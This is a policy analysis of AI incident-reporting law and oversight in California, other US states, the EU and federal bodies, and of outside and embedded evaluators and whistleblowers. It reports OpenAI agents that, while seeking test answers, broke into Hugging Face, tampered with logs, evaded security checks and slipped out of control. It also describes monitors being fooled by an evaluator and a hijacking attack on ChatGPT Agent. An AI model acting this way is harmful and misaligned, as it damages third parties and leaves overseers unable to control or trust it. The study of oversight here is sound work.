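When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law on reporting serious AI incidents, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Governor Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that only a few state bills had addressed catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that SB 53 was the first to become law.

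SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and California State Assembly analysts called it "a very light-touch approach".

### Which developers SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by training in stages.

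Stricter duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold little would have only the lighter duties. It would face no civil penalty under the law for ignoring them, because the fines apply only to large developers.

Outsiders will find it hard to check which developers are above the computing threshold, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much computing power they use. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

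### What the public sees and what only the state sees

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the time of deployment | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large developers | By the time of deployment | The public |
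| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Anonymised totals of incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | The legislature and governor |

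A safety framework must address ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used internally will evade supervision. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, but it must then keep the promise or the state can fine it, whereas the frameworks of 2025 were voluntary.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, or to keep the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised. Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026, the law's second month, but there is no evidence that SB 53 caused the change. The law does require a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

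Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as one. Under this rule, a large developer could no longer release a covered model and publish the safety results weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the duty begins only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count. A model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic's Model 2 was meant to, requires no public report. The state gets a summary of the risks from internal use only every few months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for just six weeks before the company announced it, so a quarterly summary could easily have reached the state after the public had read the system card.

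Journalists can't obtain these summaries, or the incident reports, through a public records request. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't assign anyone to approve redactions.

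The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company might care more about the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because breaking it would be embarrassing and could help others who sue the company. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

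### Trusting and verifying

SB 53 is California's attempt at the "trust but verify" approach to AI policy that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

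SB 53 gives the state few ways to check what developers disclose. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't authorize it to inspect a developer's records or test a model. The law doesn't require an outside audit either. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but it first has to learn of the violation, perhaps from a whistleblower. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement.

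Ziosi's report focuses on choices that officials still have to make about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to identify the important incident reports. It acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some of the people involved have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices. One co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, at OpenAI.

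Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the state had not yet released its official incident reporting system when the duty to report began, and offered contact details to use in the meantime. The guide also pointed out that the law doesn't define "discover", though the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

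### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event qualifies if it meets any one of them. The definition applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

The first clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury. It doesn't apply here, because OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test, not for a frontier model's weights, and no injuries have been reported. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Even a spy who copied OpenAI's best model would not trigger the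 clause unless somebody was killed or injured as a result. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider version, in which damage to property is enough.

The second clause defines an incident as harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The breach closely matches some of the dangerous conduct the law lists, which includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The agents spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems, and the company found no effect on its other public models, datasets or software packages. Nobody appears to have estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the total.

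The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again without causing the required harm. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but none of these would qualify either unless it killed or injured someone.

Only the fourth clause does not require actual harm, and here the answer is less obvious. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The clause applies only if the model does this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

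A lawyer could argue that the breach met all of these conditions. Agents had tried to tamper with logs and evade automated security checks. They were being evaluated, but on hacking, not on whether they would deceive OpenAI. And a group of agents that attacks a real company without being told to seems more dangerous than one that stays within its assigned environment.

OpenAI could reply that it had removed safeguards to see how far the models would go, and that agents searching for test answers is far less serious than agents killing 50 people. The law doesn't specify how to measure a "materially increased" risk, which leaves the question unsettled. The developer must also first decide for itself whether to file a report.

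The state decided that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the threshold is high because the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. That summary is accurate for three of the clauses but omits the fourth. The state's reading is reasonable on the whole, but the details that emerged in late August allow for others.

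Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one. That bill, SB 1047, would have set a lower threshold for reportable incidents. A model acting on its own, without a user's request, would have qualified if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident had happened. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased, but nobody would have needed to show that the agents had deceived it.

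The wording about reasonable belief would have mattered too. Suppose the July events had met SB 53's definition. If OpenAI "discovered" an incident when its security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, its report was due by 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face. If it discovered the incident only when the two companies compared notes on 20 July, it had until 4 August, two weeks after it had told everybody anyway. A company that is slow to understand its own alarms gets more time. (When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.)

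A developer can violate SB 53 without having a reportable incident, for example by ignoring its own framework. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, CBS News reported. For each violation, the state is seeking a penalty that is 1/400 of the maximum under SB 53. This choice of laws suggests that the state's lawyers found little in SB 53 to use.

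### OpenAI's request

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI said it wanted the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

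A duty to monitor would fill a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report the critical incidents they discover but not to look for them. OpenAI failed to notice the July attack while it was happening.

The definition of a serious incident is much narrower. It closely fits the break-in at Hugging Face but would exclude most of the warning signs. Agents reached the internet without permission in May and took control of a shared service inside OpenAI in early July, but neither event necessarily exposed anyone else's secrets. A law with this definition might have required OpenAI to monitor for the final stage of the July attack but let it keep the earlier stages secret. The quoted wording also doesn't specify who would learn what the monitoring found.

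OpenAI may have had commercial motives as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that the new rules could protect the company's lead because smaller competitors might struggle to pay for compliance. OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs are a fair reason to consider who would bear them, but a weak objection to monitoring itself. Any developer that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can presumably afford to monitor it, and California could limit the duty to large developers.

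### What California has changed since

By early December 2026, California had not amended SB 53's definition of an incident. In September, Governor Newsom signed two related laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on organisations that verify and audit AI. On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend further changes. The agencies had to consider, among other questions, how to widen the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

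On 18 November, Newsom backed the main proposals in the resulting 85-page report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving each company to write its own, and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Other proposals would require developers to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

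The wider definition would make more difference than the shorter deadline. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast commentary that strongly supports the plan, Wiblin explains that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The agents' unauthorised visits to the internet in May would presumably have qualified, so the state could have heard about the problem more than six weeks before the attack. The 48-hour limit alone would have changed little in July, because OpenAI announced its role within a day of recognising it.

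Requiring developers to report every loss of control would also make the sorting problem in Ziosi's report much harder. OpenAI alone might have sent California more than 80 reports, some of them trivial. Officials would have to pick out the few that mattered, and they would have less technical knowledge than the OpenAI staff who missed them in June. A state that wants early warnings will need staff who can assess the reports, and possibly a shorter form for minor events.

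None of this is law. On 1 December Newsom announced he would issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature has not yet passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

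The California legislature's choice of procedure could matter nearly as much as the bill's text, because it determines when the law takes effect. Wiblin points out that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgent bill could take effect on signature but needs two-thirds of both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and, as Wiblin says, would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wolffe reports that it would apply immediately, but this is incorrect under California's constitution.

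Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that it would be hard to keep up to date. The Department of Technology's yearly review is supposed to help, but it covers only who the law applies to, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July. California can fix the definition fairly easily because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a federal copy of SB 53 could stay out of date for much longer.

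### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined an incident similarly to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53's, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened. The state is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

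"Determining" has the same weakness as California's "discovering", and it may be worse, because a company can choose when to determine something, whereas an engineer can discover it by accident.

Illinois went further by requiring third-party safety audits in SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to do so. The yearly audits start in 2028, according to a summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. They are compliance audits, so auditors will presumably check whether a developer has done what it promised, a job California leaves to its attorney general. The audits will be useful only if developers promise something worth checking. Connecticut has a narrower law that covers whistleblowers and how staff report risks inside a company.

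A developer that wants to sell its models nationwide will probably follow the strictest state rule on each point. It would be awkward to tell New York about an incident after three days and California after fifteen, particularly since officials in the two states can share information.

The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws don't think these laws are enough. In September 2026 they jointly asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

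### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

The act is vague about how to do this, so the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code has an accepted way of showing that it obeys the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

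Signatories give most of the information the code requires to the Commission's AI Office, not the public. Before offering a model in Europe, a signatory must send the office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards. The signatory has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The office can therefore learn a lot about a model before its release, while California's regulator gets confidential summaries about internal use but otherwise sees mostly what the public sees.

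The code also handles incidents better than SB 53 does. Signatories have between two and fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm. They have five days if their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if nobody was killed or injured. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description much more easily than it fits any clause of SB 53. But the agents ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it isn't clear how far the act applies to a model that no one has offered in Europe.

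The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, or two thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model to run its own tests.

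Blankvoort and colleagues found in March 2026 that training-data summaries were missing, but this is weak evidence about how Europe's rules will work because these powers are new. At the time, companies had a legal duty to publish the summaries but faced no fine if they didn't. If the same summaries are still missing after a year of enforcement, that will be much stronger evidence.

### The federal government

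The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour. According to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, a company that discovers something alarming during tests may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the discovery involves a data breach, consumer harm, an effect on investors, or an industry-specific rule.

Securities law covers part of the problem for listed companies. Every US state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, but this duty falls mainly on the company that held the data. If OpenAI's agents had taken such information from Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to notify the people affected.

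The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include hiding a known security weakness or exaggerating a safeguard. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

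An investigation like this can get information that no disclosure law would produce, because the commission chooses the questions and the companies can't simply decline to answer. But it happens after the event, and the public may see little of the evidence unless the case ends in a lawsuit or a settlement. Deception is also easier to prove when a company has made specific claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their safeguards at length, so the commission has many statements to compare with the documents. Deception would be harder to prove against a developer that had published almost nothing, although a practice can also be unfair without being deceptive.

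The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Tam describes a framework under which the government evaluates models for cybersecurity, and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A voluntary accord might still change what companies do, because ignoring it would make them look bad. But it doesn't give anyone outside the companies a right to information, and a developer can leave when complying becomes expensive.

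Congress is considering several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, but none has become law. Tam reports that bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, or a means of shutting down a dangerous system. CNA describes a bill that would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Unlike SB 53, it targets warning signs, and it could have covered some of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

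In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, but in late 2026 Wiblin thought the votes would be hard to find and that a court challenge was the greater threat.

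Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if it finds the federal rule at least roughly as strict. Those developers would not also have to report to California, but California could still fine them for breaking the federal rule.

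## Who can check what developers say?

Under SB 53, developers write nearly everything that the state and the public read about them. Those documents can contain honest mistakes, and readers with no other source of information will often miss them.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that automated AI research posed very little risk of catastrophe, relying partly on a survey of how people inside the company used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because of problems with the sample size, the questions and their framing. METR noticed that Anthropic had drawn too much from weak evidence because METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

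False statements are even harder to catch by reading what a developer publishes. Helen Toner reportedly caught one about OpenAI's safety approvals because she asked for the paperwork. Outside assessors, government testers and a developer's own staff can all sometimes see internal records like these.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, a non-profit, worked with developers informally for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it as saying that evaluators needed formal arrangements and guaranteed access, neither of which it had yet. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR got internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

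In February 2026 METR began a more ambitious pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined how each company used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not a model was about to be released. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a joint report on 19 May. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have begun running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have survived a determined effort to stop them.

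The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

That assurance has some value, because METR saw the redacted material and readers didn't. But METR alone judged what was important. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not always tell readers. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. METR says it did this because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

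A more serious weakness was that a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its information. If a company had done so because it disliked its private report, readers would never have known that it had taken part. Ronald Dye's model describes a similar situation, in which a firm can hide a bad result because nobody knows whether it ran the test. For example, METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon isn't in the report. It may well have taken part in something else, but readers can't tell.

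Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's July index are also missing from METR's report: xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. They have the five lowest grades for information sharing, so the public learned nothing new from METR's pilot about the developers that already disclosed the least.

### What METR could not ask

Ajeya Cotra, who led the writing of the report, later described its limits on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her team had to decide in advance what argument to make about risk, then write questions to gather the information it needed. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. The team could ask whether a company's models could think in "neuralese", meaning internal numbers instead of readable English, and all four companies said theirs could not. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even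 though the answer might have suggested better questions. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without asking for the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterward, only a small group at METR could see and discuss the material. Once the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised considerations it had missed. So confidentiality probably made METR's analysis worse, as well as limiting what the public could read.

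METR could check some answers itself. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it tested the models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, to see how much they relied on readable reasoning. METR's David Rein also attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems by playing a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. A questionnaire could hardly have revealed these weaknesses, since Anthropic hadn't known about several of them. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitors and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

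### Evaluators inside the company

Cotra is especially enthusiastic about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to bring them into Anthropic. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page accord doesn't specify how they will do this.

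The companies and the evaluators therefore had to negotiate the terms themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people saying that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might carry information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

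On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Newer partners get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

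These terms fix several faults of the pilot. METR's staff can now talk to Anthropic's employees much as colleagues would, so they can ask the open questions that Cotra's team couldn't. But customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. The last exclusion could matter because a model's architecture helps determine whether it can reason without writing the reasoning down. If Anthropic withholds the details needed to check this, METR will have to rely on the company's word and on indirect tests.

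Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR.

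OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls them worthwhile but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to, and no assessor is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

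Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if an engineer describes a problem that left no records, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

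Even with good terms, outside reviewers need enough staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Placing six people at each of the four companies in its pilot would take about half of them. Its reviews can also be slow. It published its review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report 12 weeks after the report came out.

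### Government testers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, so government testing now covers xAI, which METR's pilot did not include.

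By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. It can also test models in classified settings, which a non-profit normally can't. It focuses on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

This access can lead to quick fixes. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

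The public gets much less from this testing. When CAISI announced the May agreements, it mentioned improving products and giving the government a clear understanding of AI, but it did not commit to publishing results. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not release the framework, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (ABC News, 2026).

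There are also doubts about the centre's independence. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as its director. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to AP (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. No law makes the centre permanent, so an administration that disliked its findings could presumably close it.

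Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, internal policy documents, and versions of models with some protections removed for its work on biological misuse. OpenAI also let the institute read its monitoring models' chains of thought. They met weekly, and the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

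The institute has no legal power to demand a model either, and decisions in Washington can cut off its access. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already kept the latest version of Mythos from the institute without explaining why. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. When a reporter asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

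The British institute publishes some of its findings. In 2024 it said it would aim to release selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That year it also published results from tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models that it ran jointly with its American counterpart. The public can't tell how representative the published results are.

### Insiders

Employees may already have seen incident logs that an outside assessor would spend weeks negotiating to read, but they also have the most to lose by talking about them.

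Until May 2024, OpenAI required some departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, said he gave up his shares so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

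Vox exposed the terms in May. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and bore his signature. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* notes that OpenAI removed the clauses that month. The company also told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. While the terms were secret, outsiders could easily have taken former employees' silence to mean they had no complaints.

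In July 2024 insiders also said that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports, and in October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the policy offers few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

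Since January 2026, SB 53 has offered stronger protection to a small group of employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to fix the problem, and may not punish them for doing so. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors and officers every quarter.

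An engineer who works on products or a contractor who labels data would be protected only by California's general whistleblower law, if at all. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone for speaking to a journalist or to METR.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied that he had shared its intellectual property.

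OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Korbak also says he had spent months raising concerns inside the company. SB 53 could protect him for that if the concerns met its standard. He would have to show that raising them contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Whoever is right, the remaining staff now have a reason to be careful around assessors. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak. An embedded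 evaluator will learn less if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly.

Whistleblowing policies at other companies vary in quality. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable as written, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai.

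### Who pays the people who check?

| | Access | Independence | Funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | Top internal models, and answers to agreed questions | Companies could leave silently | Donors, plus free use of companies' models | No veto, but companies could redact |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | Anthropic chose the evaluator | METR planned to use its own money | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
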